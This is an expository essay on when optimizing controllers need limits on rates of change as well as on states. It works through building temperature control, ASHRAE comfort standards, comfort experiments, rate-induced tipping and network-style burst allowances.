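# Limits on rates of change, as well as states, for autonomous optimizing agents

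## Optimizing agents, side effects and the building example

A heating and cooling controller can keep a room between 16 and 30 °C all day and still let the temperature swing by several degrees within an hour. The limit restricts the temperature at each moment, but not how fast it changes or how often it reverses direction. Designers usually keep optimizing systems from doing harm with similar thresholds on the state of the world, and the question is when limits should also cover how fast, how far and for how long things change. Buildings are a good place to start because the variable that matters is a single number that a cheap sensor can measure, whereas an AI agent that edits files or runs errands has no such number.

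The band is realistic. Shi and Jones (2026), in *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, used it for a simulated family house in Brussels when nobody is home, and narrowed it to 21 to 25 °C when somebody is. At 20:00 on a weekday the lower bound therefore jumps by 5 kelvin (K), which is the same as 5 degrees Celsius. A room that has cooled to 16 °C has to be back at 21 °C by then, but warming it slowly through the afternoon and heating it quickly in the last hour satisfy the two bands equally well.

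### Agents, side effects and two kinds of limit

An optimizing agent here means a system that chooses actions to score as well as it can on an objective. It may choose them by solving a model of its surroundings or by applying a learned policy, a function fitted in training that maps observations to actions. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) used "optimizer" more narrowly, for a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A planning controller meets this definition, but a bottle cap does not, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything. A trained neural network may or may not meet it, and its behavior alone is not enough to tell. A controller can warm and cool a room whether or not it searches internally,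 so the broader sense is enough for most of what follows.

A side effect is a change the agent causes that is not part of its objective. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) traces side effects to what the objective leaves out. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path. Breaking the vase does not reduce the robot's reward, and even a tiny advantage on the task can lead an agent to cause a large disruption elsewhere.

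Damage that a task requires is not a side effect. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares breaking the vase with breaking eggs for an omelette. The agent can avoid the vase by taking a slightly longer route, but it cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents (language models that write and run programs), uses a similar test. One of its conditions for calling an outcome unintended is that a careful, competent agent could have finished the task without it. Typical cases are deleting unrelated files and weakening a system's global configuration when the user asked for an update to one service.

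By the same reasoning, a fast temperature swing is a side effect of an objective that counts only energy. None of these three works covers heating, so the comparison is an inference, but the mechanism looks the same, in that the objective does not penalize the swing.

Dierking, Khabbazi and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Supervisory HVAC Control for Linear Objectives*, wrote the two kinds of limit next to each other (HVAC stands for heating, ventilation and air conditioning). With y(k) for the temperature at step k, and Δt for the length of a step in hours, the conditions are:

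y_min(k) ≤ y(k) ≤ y_max(k)

r_min(k) ≤ (y(k) − y(k−1)) / Δt ≤ r_max(k)

The upper line is a state limit, which bounds the value of a variable at each moment. The lower line is a rate limit, which bounds how fast the variable changes; the simulations used 2 °C per hour in either direction. Unlike a state limit, a rate limit requires storing the previous measurement. The designer must also choose which variable to track. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a spinning fan can be a constant environment or a constantly changing one, depending on how the designer represents it. The blades' position changes constantly, while their speed stays nearly the same.

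That decision is easy for a room, which makes buildings a favorable case. Krakovna and colleagues observed that fixed constraints work well when designers know exactly what the agent must avoid, but are too inflexible as a general rule against side effects.

### One cycle of predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model and forecasts to plan ahead, applies the first action of the plan, then plans again. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) ran an MPC controller for a month in an occupied Indiana house with an electric heat pump (*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*). The controller worked in one-hour steps and planned 24 hours ahead.

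At the 14:00 step, the controller reads the indoor temperature from a sensor in the return-air duct, then fetches forecasts of outdoor temperature and sunshine for the next day. A separate statistical model uses the weather and the time of day to estimate how much heat the house will gain from sun, people and appliances.

The controller then searches for the sequence of hourly heating powers with the lowest total cost over the 24 hours. The cost has three parts: electricity at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, a charge on the highest power drawn, and a penalty for each degree of deviation from the occupants' target temperature, which was 18 °C from midnight to 6 a.m. and 20 °C otherwise. A model of the house predicts the temperatures each candidate sequence would produce, so the controller can compare sequences over the whole day.

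The controller carries out only the first hour of the winning plan, by sending the thermostat a setpoint rounded to the nearest half degree. At 15:00 it discards the other 23 hours, measures again and makes a new plan. The new measurement lets it correct for errors in the last forecast and the model. After correction for weather, the heat pump used 18.1% less energy with the controller than with a constant setpoint, with a wide 95% interval of 4.4 to 30.9%.

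### The room as one resistor and one capacitor

The model inside such a controller can be very small. Dierking and colleagues started from a thermal circuit in which temperature plays the part of voltage and heat the part of charge:

C · dT/dt = (T_out − T)/R + heating + other gains

T is the indoor temperature and dT/dt is its rate of change, in degrees per hour. C is the thermal capacitance, the heat needed to warm the room by one degree. For a house in West Lafayette, Indiana, the fitted value was 7.08 kWh per degree, in a slightly larger model that also includes the walls and floors, which change temperature more slowly. The term (T_out − T)/R is the heat that leaks through the envelope, and it is negative when the air outside is colder. R is the thermal resistance, 2.15 degrees per kilowatt in that house, so a 14 K difference causes a heat loss of about 6.5 kW. "Heating" is the heat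 the equipment supplies, and it is negative for cooling. "Other gains" covers sunlight, body heat, lights and appliances, and in practice also any mismatch between the model and the real house.

Now switch the equipment off and ignore the other gains. Dividing by C leaves dT/dt = (T_out − T)/τ, where τ = R × C is the time constant. Dierking and colleagues took τ = 8.96 hours from averages over more than 2,000 homes. If the room is at 21 °C and the air outside at 7 °C, the difference is 14 K and the room starts to cool at 14/8.96, or about 1.6 K per hour. Nobody has done anything to it. The drift slows as the gap closes, and the exact solution over a step of length Δt is

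T(next) = T_out + (T − T_out) · e^(−Δt/τ)

which gives a fall of 1.5 K in the first hour and brings the room down to 16 °C after about four. Buildings differ a good deal here. The fitted values for the Indiana house imply a time constant near 15 hours and an initial drift of only 0.9 K per hour.

Some building controls rely on this drift. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of control methods, describes a "zero energy band", a range within which the room's temperature is left to drift and no energy is used to heat or cool it.

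The room's temperature drifts even when the controller does nothing, so a rate limit on temperature can require the controller to act. In the example above, a limit of 1 K per hour would force the heating to come on. A move limit, which restricts how much the agent's own action can change from one step to the next, would let the heating stay off, because its action would not change.

The same equation shows how fast the equipment can change the temperature. The heat pump in the Indiana simulations could draw 4.5 kW of electricity, which provides about 19 kW of cooling on a 30 °C day. At 7.08 kWh per degree, that cools the house by at most 2.7 K per hour, before counting the heat that leaks in. So this house could not cool by 5 K in an hour even if its temperature bounds allowed it, because its modest equipment and heavy construction already limited the rate. A light room with an oversized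 heater or cooler could change that fast.

### Hard and soft constraints

Under a hard constraint, the controller minimizes energy only over plans whose predicted temperatures never leave the band. A soft constraint allows plans that leave the band but penalizes them. The controller then minimizes energy plus w times the violation, where the violation is the number of kelvins outside the band and the weight w is the penalty per kelvin.

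Hard constraints can leave the controller without a feasible plan. If the room starts the day at 15 °C, or if the sun heats it past the upper bound in a house without cooling, no plan satisfies the constraint. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) explain in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* that the solver then has no solution to return and the controller fails. The standard remedy, according to Shi and Jones, is to add a slack variable, an amount by which the plan may overstep the band, and penalize it in the objective. If the penalty grows in proportion to the violation, then above some threshold weight the soft problem gives exactly the hard solution whenever one exists. When none exists, the soft solution approaches the plan with the least violation as the weight grows.

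Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost*, measured the effects of this choice in two-week tests of a simulated house with floor heating and no cooling. They counted violation in kelvin-hours (Kh), or one kelvin outside the bounds for one hour. Their hard-constrained MPC still left an average of 4.34 Kh per test, although its forecasts were exact. A soft version with a weight of 2 left 6.47 Kh, and the hard version used about 7% more energy than the soft one. At the lowest weight they tested, the optimal plan was not to heat at all. The violation then came to 2,390 Kh, an average of about 7 K outside the bounds over the two weeks.

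A hard limit therefore applies only to the plan, and the room follows the plan only as far as the model and the forecasts are right. Designers can also make a rate limit hard or soft, but even a hard one restricts only the planned rate of change.

### Planners and learned policies

In MPC the predicted temperatures are variables in the optimization problem, so a designer can limit their rate of change by adding an inequality. For instance, if the step is an hour, the designer can require that T(k+1) exceed T(k) by no more than 2 K, and the solver rules out plans that break this limit. Reiter and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a vehicle, where a speed limit can be added directly as a constraint if the model predicts velocity accurately. Velocity is itself a rate of change, so the example applies to room temperature in nearly the same way.

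A learned policy has no explicit plan to which a designer could add such a limit. Liebeskind and colleagues used reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) to train networks that take in 27 numbers, including the distance to each temperature bound, the previous heating level and forecasts up to 12 hours ahead. The networks output only the compressor setting for the next 15 minutes. Their designers specified no intermediate temperature prediction that an inequality could constrain. One step takes 22 microseconds, while the MPC takes about four seconds to solve its plan. The network is fast because the optimization was done in advance, during training, which is also when a designer has to express most limits on outcomes.

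Liebeskind and colleagues tried two ways of doing that. One subtracts a fixed penalty for violation from the reward. The other, a Lagrangian method, raises the penalty during training while the estimated violation exceeds its target. Even the Lagrangian method limits only an expected, discounted total of violation over the training conditions, not the temperature at each step. Its two variants left 7.49 and 12.65 Kh of violation, compared with 4.34 Kh for the hard-constrained MPC. The comparison somewhat favors the MPC, which received forecasts of the heat from people and appliances that the learners did not. Still, the result fits the survey by Reiter and colleagues, who rated constraint handling "inherent" in MPC and "hard to achieve" in reinforcement learning. The two approaches differed little in energy use. With a weight of 2 on violation, the difference was at most 2%, though the learners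 had about twice the violation.

Limits on the agent's own actions are easier to impose. The software around these networks already clips their output to the range between off and full power. Since the previous setting is known, a designer could also clip the change from one setting to the next, which would give a move limit without requiring a plan. This would limit the heat pump's actions, but the room's temperature could still drift.

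The border between the two designs is, as Mulayim and colleagues put it, "blurry". For example, the learning controller in their house adjusted its model and cost function from data, but it still solved a planning problem every hour, using predicted temperatures that a designer could bound. Hubinger and colleagues raise the case of a network that comes to run its own search because searching helped it score well in training. It would be a planner by their definition, but for the purpose of setting limits it belongs with the learned policies, because its designers would not have written the plan and might not know where in the network to find it.

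## When the speed of change does the harm

A change in room temperature can make someone uncomfortable because of the temperature reached, the size of the change, or its speed. A state limit, such as 21 to 25 °C, restricts the temperature reached. Restricting the size of the change requires a bound on how far the temperature can move from a starting point or within a set period, and restricting its speed requires a rate limit.

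The level a variable reaches, its distance from where it started, and its rate of change are usually hard to separate as causes of harm because they occur together. A room that warms from 22 °C at 2 K per hour is at 25 °C after 90 minutes, 3 K above where it began and still warming at 2 K per hour. If the occupant complains then, any of the three could be the reason. The designer needs to know which, because a rate limit only postpones the complaint if the level is the cause, and a state limit does not prevent a fast swing within the allowed range.

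### The ASHRAE limits on drifts and ramps

ASHRAE, the American Society of Heating, Refrigerating and Air-Conditioning Engineers, publishes a comfort standard, Standard 55, that limits changes in temperature as well as temperatures. The limits apply to the operative temperature, roughly the average of the air temperature and the temperature of the surrounding surfaces. A drift is a passive change in one direction, and a ramp is one that the equipment produces. Favero, Sartori and Carlucci (2021), in *Human thermal comfort under dynamic conditions*, give the limits from the 2017 edition, to which the last column here adds the average speed:

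| Period (h) | Largest change allowed (K) | Average speed at the limit (K per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 0.8 |

ASHRAE (2023) has since issued a new edition with simplified methods for judging comfort. A separate rule covers temperatures that repeatedly rise and fall with a period of 15 minutes or less, limiting the swing to 1.1 K from peak to peak. Slower cycles count as drifts or ramps. The limits apply only to changes that the occupants do not control.

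Each row of the table is a window limit, and a room has to meet all five at once. If it warms by 1.1 K in the first quarter of an hour, it can warm by only 0.6 K in the second. The permitted average rate falls from 4.4 to 0.8 K per hour as the period gets longer, so there is no single speed limit.

The unheated room from the previous section starts at 21 °C, with 7 °C outside and a time constant of 8.96 hours. It cools by 1.5 K in the first hour, which is well within the limit. After two hours it has lost 2.8 K, which is right at the limit, and after four hours it has lost 5 K, which is far over. The room therefore breaks the standard's four-hour limit, although it never cools fast enough to break the 15-minute or one-hour limits.

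### The experiments behind the numbers

Favero and colleagues think the limits probably come from laboratory studies published between 1970 and 1980. *Literature Review on Thermal Comfort in Transient Conditions* (Hensen, 1990) reviewed those studies and similar ones, and found conflicting results on whether fast changes are worse than slow ones.

Sprague and McNall tested 192 college-age subjects in 1970, in air whose temperature rose and fell in a triangular wave around 25.6 °C. The swings measured 0.6 to 3.3 K from peak to peak, at speeds of 1.7 to 10.9 K per hour. Sprague and McNall concluded that no serious complaints should occur as long as

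(swing)² × (cycles per hour) < 4.6 K² per hour

The speed of a triangular wave is twice its swing times the number of cycles per hour, so this caps swing multiplied by speed, and larger swings have to be slower. Hensen found this strange, because a body that stores heat should smooth out rapid changes and so tolerate larger swings when they are faster. He concluded that the body's temperature regulation must be responsible, and that the rate of change is very important. He also noted that it was unclear what Sprague and McNall had counted as acceptable, and that they had validated the formula at only two fluctuation rates.

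Their formula is for air temperature. If the walls stay at a constant temperature, the operative temperature swings only half as much as the air, so Hensen reduced the 4.6 to about 1.2. Swing times speed must then stay below 2.4, so the temperature can change at up to about 2.2 K per hour when the swing is 1.1 K. ASHRAE's 1981 rule for cycles used the same two numbers. It capped the speed at 2.2 K per hour for swings above 1.1 K and left smaller swings unrestricted. The 2017 table also uses both numbers, with limits of 1.1 K for a quarter of an hour and 2.2 K for one hour. Hensen did not derive the rule from the formula, and the match could be a coincidence.

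In a much larger experiment with similar results, Rohles and colleagues exposed 804 subjects to temperature cycles with rates of 1.1 to 4.4 K per hour, and found conditions acceptable as long as the rate stayed within 3.3 K per hour and the swing within 3.3 K. But when Wyon and colleagues let subjects control the size of the swings, the subjects accepted larger swings when the temperature changed faster. Wyon's explanation was the physical one Hensen had expected. Skin temperature lags behind air temperature, so a fast swing is partly over before the skin has followed it. McIntyre and Griffiths objected that the walls had changed temperature much more slowly than the air, and that the subjects had voted only when they spontaneously felt too hot or too cold. They argued that the tolerated range, measured in operative temperature, was smaller than in steady conditions.

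Two further experiments changed temperature at rates that few buildings reach. Nevins and colleagues exposed 18 subjects to swings of 10 K at an average of 19 K per hour, and found no clear sign that fluctuation widened or narrowed the acceptable range. Hensen later estimated from their raw data that the largest acceptable swing was about 2.8 K, slightly less than the width of the steady comfort zone. Wyon's group later tested 16 subjects at 15 to 60 K per hour, but the chamber damped the swings by up to 75% below head level, so most of the body felt much milder swings.

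Hensen attributed the contradictions to differences in voting scales, definitions of "acceptable", the subjects' activities and the subjects themselves. Overall, he judged that the acceptable temperature range is widest when the temperature is steady and narrows as the cycles get faster, although frequency hardly matters for swings below about 1 K. On that reading, the 1981 rule for cycles was adequate, if a little conservative.

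The evidence on ramps was more limited. McIntyre and Griffiths found no difference between steady conditions and ramps of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 K per hour in how far the temperature could deviate from neutral. Berglund and Gonzalez found that people tolerated larger deviations at 1.0 and 1.5 K per hour than at 0.5, but they asked only whether the temperature was acceptable, which gives wider ranges than the usual comfort votes. In *Occupant acceptability of eight-hour-long temperature ramps in the summer*, Berglund and Gonzalez (1978) described changes of 0.5 K per hour from the optimum as almost undetectable. They then let the temperature rise through a whole working day, and by Hensen's account, more than 80% of subjects accepted a rise from 23 to 27 °C at 0.6 K per hour. Hensen cautioned that people tolerate more heat in the afternoon than in the morning, so the result probably holds only for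 rising temperatures during the daytime.

Hensen proposed applying the 2.2 K per hour limit for cycles to faster ramps because he had found no evidence against it. This argument is weak because a cycle returns the occupant to the starting temperature, while a ramp moves them further from it the longer it lasts. The experiments on cycles therefore provide little evidence about how far a ramp can go.

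### Thirty-eight people and a discomfort button

Favero and colleagues tested ramps directly. Between September 2019 and January 2020, 38 people (29 women and 9 men, median age 26.5) did their ordinary office work in two small climate chambers in Trondheim, Norway. The temperature stayed at about 22 °C for half an hour, then rose or fell at 1.4, 2.2, 3.4 or 4.4 K per hour, the average speeds in the first four rows of the ASHRAE table. Each participant went through several ramps in random order. The researchers did not tell participants that the temperature would change, and did not let them adjust their clothing or the room.

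Participants pressed a button when they were uncomfortable enough to "take action to restore a comfort condition". If they gave the temperature as a reason, the ramp stopped. There were 104 such presses in 155 warming ramps and 119 in 159 cooling ramps. Participants made 83% of their cold complaints and 30% of their warm complaints while the change was still within the ASHRAE limits. The limits were therefore too loose for cooling and stricter than necessary for warming.

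To find out what drove the complaints, Favero and colleagues used survival analysis, a set of methods for modeling the time until an event. It can use the ramps that ended without a press, since each of them still shows that the person lasted at least that long. The central quantity is the hazard, the rate at which people press the button at a given moment among those who have not yet pressed it. In a Cox model, each predictor multiplies the hazard by some factor, the hazard ratio, and the analyst does not have to assume how the hazard changes over time. The ratios below for residence and time of day are the published ones, and the others follow from the published coefficients:

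| Predictor | Hazard ratio, warming | Hazard ratio, cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Each further kelvin of change | 2.13 | 2.60 |
| Each degree warmer at the start | 2.39 | not significant |
| More than 3 years in Norway | 2.91 | 1.85 |
| Afternoon instead of morning | not significant | 0.60 |
| Each unit of body mass index | 1.18 | not significant |

Favero and colleagues concluded that warm discomfort follows the absolute temperature, while cold discomfort follows the relative change. Their coefficients support this more strongly than their list of significant predictors does. If only the absolute temperature matters, starting one degree warmer should have the same effect as warming by one more degree, because both lead to the same temperature. On the warming ramps, the ratios for these two effects are close, at 2.39 and 2.13.

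By the same reasoning, people on the cooling ramps should be less likely to complain of cold if they start warmer. In the first cooling model, which still included the starting temperature, each kelvin of cooling added 0.89 to the logarithm of the hazard, so each extra degree at the start should have subtracted about 0.89. The estimate was +0.34 with a standard error of 0.29, about four standard errors from the prediction, so absolute temperature alone does not explain the cold complaints. The starting temperatures were all close to 22 °C, so the result may not extend to rooms that start much warmer or colder.

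Relative change measures how far the temperature has moved. A drop from 22 to 20 °C is a change of 2 K whether it takes half an hour or an hour and a half. The Cox models did not include ramp speed as a predictor. Favero and colleagues used it only to compare survival curves, where people did complain sooner on faster ramps. But faster ramps also reach any given temperature change sooner, so that would happen even if speed had no effect of its own.

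The design makes it difficult to separate the effects of speed and distance. A Cox model compares people at the same elapsed time, when those on the fastest ramps have also moved furthest, so the coefficient for distance could include an effect of speed. If speed itself caused cold discomfort, the survival curves for different cooling ramps should separate almost immediately, whereas an effect of distance should build up over time. Favero and colleagues saw similar survival early on and a clearer contrast later, which is some evidence for distance. A better test would be to cool rooms by the same 2 K at different speeds, then hold them at that temperature.

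The asymmetry may come from how neurons in the spinal cord respond to temperature. Favero and colleagues cite recordings by Ran and colleagues in which the neurons that responded to heat tracked the absolute temperature and kept firing as long as the heat lasted. Those that responded to cold tracked the size of the drop, with no visible effect of its speed, and adapted quickly once the temperature was steady. If cold discomfort adapts in the same way, it depends on how far the temperature has fallen from a recent level, not from its level at breakfast. A limit on the change over the last hour or two would fit that better than a fixed band or a cap on speed.

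The participants were mostly young and female, the air was nearly still, and the tests took place in cold months. Pressing a button also takes less effort than getting up to change a thermostat, so people may have complained earlier than they would have acted at work.

A summer experiment found the ASHRAE limits too strict. *Thermal Comfort and Cognitive Performance Under Peak Demand Air-conditioning Management Strategies* (Zhang, 2016) studied direct load control, which switches air conditioners off for part of each cycle to reduce peak electricity demand. Zhang simulated 48 versions for a lecture theater in Sydney and reproduced eight of them in a climate chamber with 56 students. Average acceptability was above the usual 80% threshold in all eight. Zhang called the 2013 edition of the standard "overly conservative" about cycles, ramps and drifts.

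This fits the warm half of the Trondheim results and does not contradict the cold half. When the air conditioner switches off in a heat wave, the room warms, and Favero and colleagues also found the limits too strict for warming. When it comes back on, the room cools from a warm starting point, so the cooling may be a relief. Physiologists use the term alliesthesia for the way the same stimulus can be pleasant or unpleasant depending on the state of the body. *Evaluating Dynamic Thermal Comfort under Demand Response Events* used a comfort model based on alliesthesia to assess changing setpoints in two buildings, and found that the standard steady-state model captures neither the pleasant nor the unpleasant effects of such changes. A rate limit that is the same for warming and cooling also ignores whether a change is pleasant or unpleasant.

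### When a system cannot keep up

The comfort experiments give good reasons to limit level and distance, but only a weak one to limit speed. The strongest argument for limiting speed comes from mathematics. Some systems have a safe resting state under every fixed condition, yet fail if the conditions change too fast. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) called this rate-dependent tipping, or R-tipping, and distinguished it from tipping caused by a resting state losing its stability or by random noise. Later papers call it rate-induced tipping.

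Their simplest example has a state x and an outside condition λ that rises at a constant rate r:

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ,  dλ/dt = r

Here μ is a fixed positive number. When λ is constant, the state x stops changing at the two points where (x + λ)² = μ. The lower one, x = −λ − √μ, is stable, and the state returns to it after a small push. The upper one, x = −λ + √μ, is a threshold beyond which x grows without bound. When λ increases, both points move down and stay 2√μ apart. Every value of λ therefore has a stable state with the same safety margin, so there are no unsafe values for a limit on λ to exclude.

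Now let λ rise, and define z = x + λ, the position of the state relative to the moving pair of points. Its rate of change is the sum of the two equations:

dz/dt = z² − μ + r

If r is less than μ, this has a stable resting point at z = −√(μ − r), and the state follows the moving equilibrium at a constant lag, however far λ eventually goes. With μ = 1 and r = 0.75, the lag is 0.5. If r is greater than μ, the right-hand side is positive for every z, so there is no resting point, and z keeps increasing, crosses the threshold and escapes. The critical rate depends on the state the system starts in. It is exactly μ for a system that starts at or below the midpoint between the resting point and the threshold, and lower for one that starts closer to the threshold. With μ = 1, a system that starts at z = 0.5 escapes if r exceeds 0.75.

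Exceeding the critical rate for a short time does no lasting harm. If λ stops rising before z reaches √μ, the state returns to the stable point. Solving the equation for μ = 1, from a start at the stable point, shows how far λ can move at each speed before it is too late:

| Speed of λ | Time until too late | Distance moved by then |
|---|---|---|
| instant jump | 0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 1.57 | 3.1 |
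| 1.25 | 4.43 | 5.5 |
| 1 or less | never | no limit |

This has the same general shape as the ASHRAE table, which allows larger changes over longer periods but at lower average speeds. Nobody derived the ASHRAE limits this way, and people's response to a cool office does not grow without bound. But the example shows why limits over several window lengths can suit a system that needs time to adjust better than a single maximum speed.

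Ashwin and colleagues gave a simple rule for systems that recover at a steady proportional rate. The lag behind a moving equilibrium is the equilibrium's speed multiplied by the system's recovery time, and the system tips when the lag reaches a critical distance. If a system recovers with a time constant of 5 hours and can tolerate a lag of 2 units, its equilibrium must move no faster than 0.4 units per hour. So even here the immediate cause of failure is the system's distance from its moving equilibrium, and speed matters because it sets that distance.

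The rule can greatly overestimate the safe rate when recovery weakens away from the resting point, as in the example above. There, using the full distance to the threshold as the critical distance gives a safe rate of 4μ, four times the true value.

Another of their examples isolates the effect of speed. The equilibrium shifts smoothly by 8 units and then stops. Its stability and the region from which the system returns to it stay the same throughout. With the speed parameter at 4.76, the system follows the shift and settles at the new position. At 4.8, less than 1% faster, it escapes. The shift starts and ends at the same levels in both runs. Ashwin and colleagues found the same behavior in a very simple model of the global climate, where the temperature recovered when the speed parameter was 0.18 per year and ran away at 0.19.

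Sometimes, though, slower change is more dangerous. Ashwin and colleagues also described systems that tip when a condition moves slowly through a dangerous range but survive if it passes through quickly. A rate limit would harm such systems by keeping them in the dangerous range longer.

The best-known physical example is peat soil. Its microbes release heat as they break down carbon, and warmer soil speeds them up. *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (2015) describes a model by Wieczorek and colleagues in which the soil has a globally stable state at every fixed air temperature. If the air warms faster than a critical rate, however, the soil releases a sharp burst of carbon, which is known as the compost-bomb instability. The soil can return to its stable state afterward, because it has no other, so a check of only the final soil state could miss the carbon already released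 into the atmosphere.

*Rate-Induced Tipping to Metastable Zombie Fires* (2022) gave the soil model a more realistic description of microbial respiration. In the revised model, the soil tipped into a long-lasting hot state under realistic scenarios of global warming and summer heat waves. Both results come from models of a physical process, and neither work reports observing peat tip because of the rate of warming.

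Recent work has extended the idea to ecology and prediction. Two papers from 2026, *A minimal model for rate-induced tipping to extinction* and *Rate-induced tipping in a solvable model with the Allee effect*, apply it to populations. The Allee effect is a fall in a population's growth rate when it becomes sparse, which can create a threshold below which the population dies out. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) attributes rate-induced tipping to conditions that change over a much shorter time than the system's relaxation time, the time it needs to settle. It also cautions that rate-induced and noise-induced tipping are not strictly separate, since random disturbances that persist for a while act much like a trend.

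*Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026) covers systems that move in discrete steps under a changing control input, which is closer to how a digital controller works. At each step, the system tends to return to its resting point, but a change in the input moves that point. The system can tip even if it is locally stable at every fixed value of the input. An engineer who tests one setting after another, letting the system settle each time, could therefore find every setting safe and still miss this failure.

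The room model from the previous section cannot tip in this way. Its equation is linear, so the pull back toward equilibrium grows in proportion to the lag, and there is no threshold to cross. If the heating is off and the outdoor temperature falls by 1 K per hour, a room with a time constant of 8.96 hours settles at about 9 K warmer than the air outside. A rate limit on room temperature therefore needs a different justification, such as its effect on the people inside.

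## How limits on change are written and used in building control

A controller can limit changes in the room's temperature or in its own actions, and the limit can apply per step, per hour or over several periods at once. The table lists the main options next to the plain state limit, where y is the room temperature, u is the controller's action (such as heating power), k is the step number and Δt is the length of a step in hours.

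| Form | Condition | What the controller has to remember |
|---|---|---|
| State limit | y_min ≤ y(k) ≤ y_max | nothing |
| Rate limit | −r·Δt ≤ y(k) − y(k−1) ≤ r·Δt | the last temperature |
| Move limit | −m ≤ u(k) − u(k−1) ≤ m | its last action |
| Window limit | any two temperatures at most W hours apart differ by at most D, often for several pairs of W and D | all temperatures from the last W hours |
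| Burst allowance | the change in any period of τ hours is at most b + r·τ | one running total |

### What each form leaves open

A rate limit does not restrict how long a change can go on. If a designer treated ASHRAE's one-hour limit of 2.2 K as a rate limit of 2.2 K per hour, a room could warm by 8.8 K in four hours, while the standard allows 3.3 K. A state limit would stop the rise sooner, but perhaps not soon enough. At that rate, a room can cross the 21 to 25 °C band in 1.8 hours. This 4 K change satisfies both the band and the rate limit, but it is well over what the standard allows in two hours or in four.

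The hourly change that a per-step limit allows depends on the length of the step. A limit of 0.5 K per step allows 2 K per hour with 15-minute steps, but 6 K per hour if an engineer later shortens the steps to five minutes. Writing the limit per hour avoids this but makes it more sensitive to measurement noise. With five-minute steps, 2 K per hour allows a change of only 0.17 K between readings, so two readings that are off by 0.1 K in opposite directions exceed the limit even if the temperature is constant.

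The controller in *MPC for Energy Efficient HVAC Control with Humidity and Latent Heat Considerations* (2019) limits changes in the supply air's temperature to 0.56 °C per minute and changes in airflow to 0.37 kg/s per minute. Its steps last five minutes, so in one step the air can become 2.8 °C warmer or colder and the flow can change by 40% of its maximum. These limits apply to the air that the equipment blows into the room. They would be very loose for the room itself, which responds much more slowly and has a time constant of about 19 hours in that model.

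The room temperature can still drift under a move limit, and a change in the weather can make the drift large. Suppose the heating balances the heat loss of a room with a time constant of 8.96 hours, and a cold front then lowers the outdoor temperature by 10 K. If the controller leaves the heating unchanged, the room cools by 3.6 K in four hours, more than the standard allows. A strict move limit can make the drift worse by delaying the extra heating.

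Limits on net change within a time window permit oscillation. A room could warm by 1.1 K in a quarter of an hour, cool by 1.1 K in the next, and repeat this all day while satisfying all five ASHRAE limits, because its temperature would stay within a 1.1 K range. Yet its temperature would move by a total of 4.4 K every hour. The longest window is four hours, so a room could also warm by 3.3 K every four hours indefinitely if no state limit stopped it.

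### Burst allowances from computer networks

Network engineers have a compact way to allow short bursts while restricting the long-run rate. Le Boudec and Thiran, in *Min-plus System Theory Applied to Communication Networks*, write it as

x(t) − x(s) ≤ b + r·(t − s) for all s ≤ t

where x(t) is the number of bits a source has sent up to time t. The source can send b bits at once, but no more than r bits per second over the long run. Engineers often picture a bucket that holds up to b tokens and gains r tokens per second, with each bit costing one token. Several such limits can apply together, in which case the smallest allowance counts. One internet service specification combines a limit on the peak rate with a limit on the sustained rate in this way.

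The ASHRAE limits have the same shape, and three buckets are enough to reproduce them:

| b (K) | r (K per hour) | Periods for which this bucket gives the ASHRAE limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 15 and 30 minutes |
| 1.6 | 0.6 | 1 and 2 hours |
| 2.3 | 0.25 | 2 and 4 hours |

For each of the five periods, the smallest of the three allowances equals the published limit. This is an inference from the numbers, and ASHRAE does not present its limits this way. The buckets also cover periods between the rows of the standard, such as 40 minutes. Beyond four hours they allow another 0.25 K per hour, for a total of 8.3 K over a day, so they still need a state limit.

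Temperature differs from network traffic in that it can go back down. The number of bits sent only grows, so net change and total change are the same thing. For a room, the designer has to choose between them. A bucket for warming can follow the rule

level(next) = the smaller of b and level + r·Δt − rise

and the limit holds as long as the level stays at or above zero. If a fall counts as a negative rise, it refills the bucket, and the limit applies to net warming. A matching bucket can cover cooling. If rises and falls both drain the same bucket, the limit applies to total movement and rules out the oscillating room above, which moves 4.4 K in an hour when the allowance is 2.2 K.

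If the limit counts total movement, however, small fluctuations can break it. *Winter Demand Response Using Baseboard Heaters*, by Fournier, Leduc and Nadrault, reports that modern thermostats that meet the Canadian standard let the room temperature fluctuate by less than 0.5 K, which people do not notice. A temperature that rises and falls by 0.4 K every 15 minutes moves 3.2 K per hour, which would break the limit. A designer who counts total movement would probably have to ignore small changes.

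Enforcement also differs between networks and buildings. In a network, a device called a shaper holds excess data in a buffer until it can be sent within the limit. A building controller can similarly delay its own actions, but it cannot delay heat from the sun. A bucket limit on heating power is therefore easy to enforce, while enforcing one on room temperature depends on good predictions and equipment powerful enough to counteract the weather.

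*Demand Response Using Service Curves* applies similar mathematics to heating systems, air conditioners and car batteries, with the inequality reversed. A real-time signal can reduce how fast a customer draws power, but the contract guarantees a minimum amount of energy over any window of a given length, which limits how long a cut in supply can keep a house from heating.

### Storing the past in the state

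Everything in the last column of the opening table is a number or a list of numbers that a controller can store. Once it does, a limit on change becomes an ordinary state limit. For a rate limit, the designer extends the state from y(k) to the pair y(k) and y(k−1), and defines z(k) = y(k) − y(k−1). The condition

−r·Δt ≤ z(k) ≤ r·Δt

has the same form as a temperature band. Control engineers call this state augmentation.

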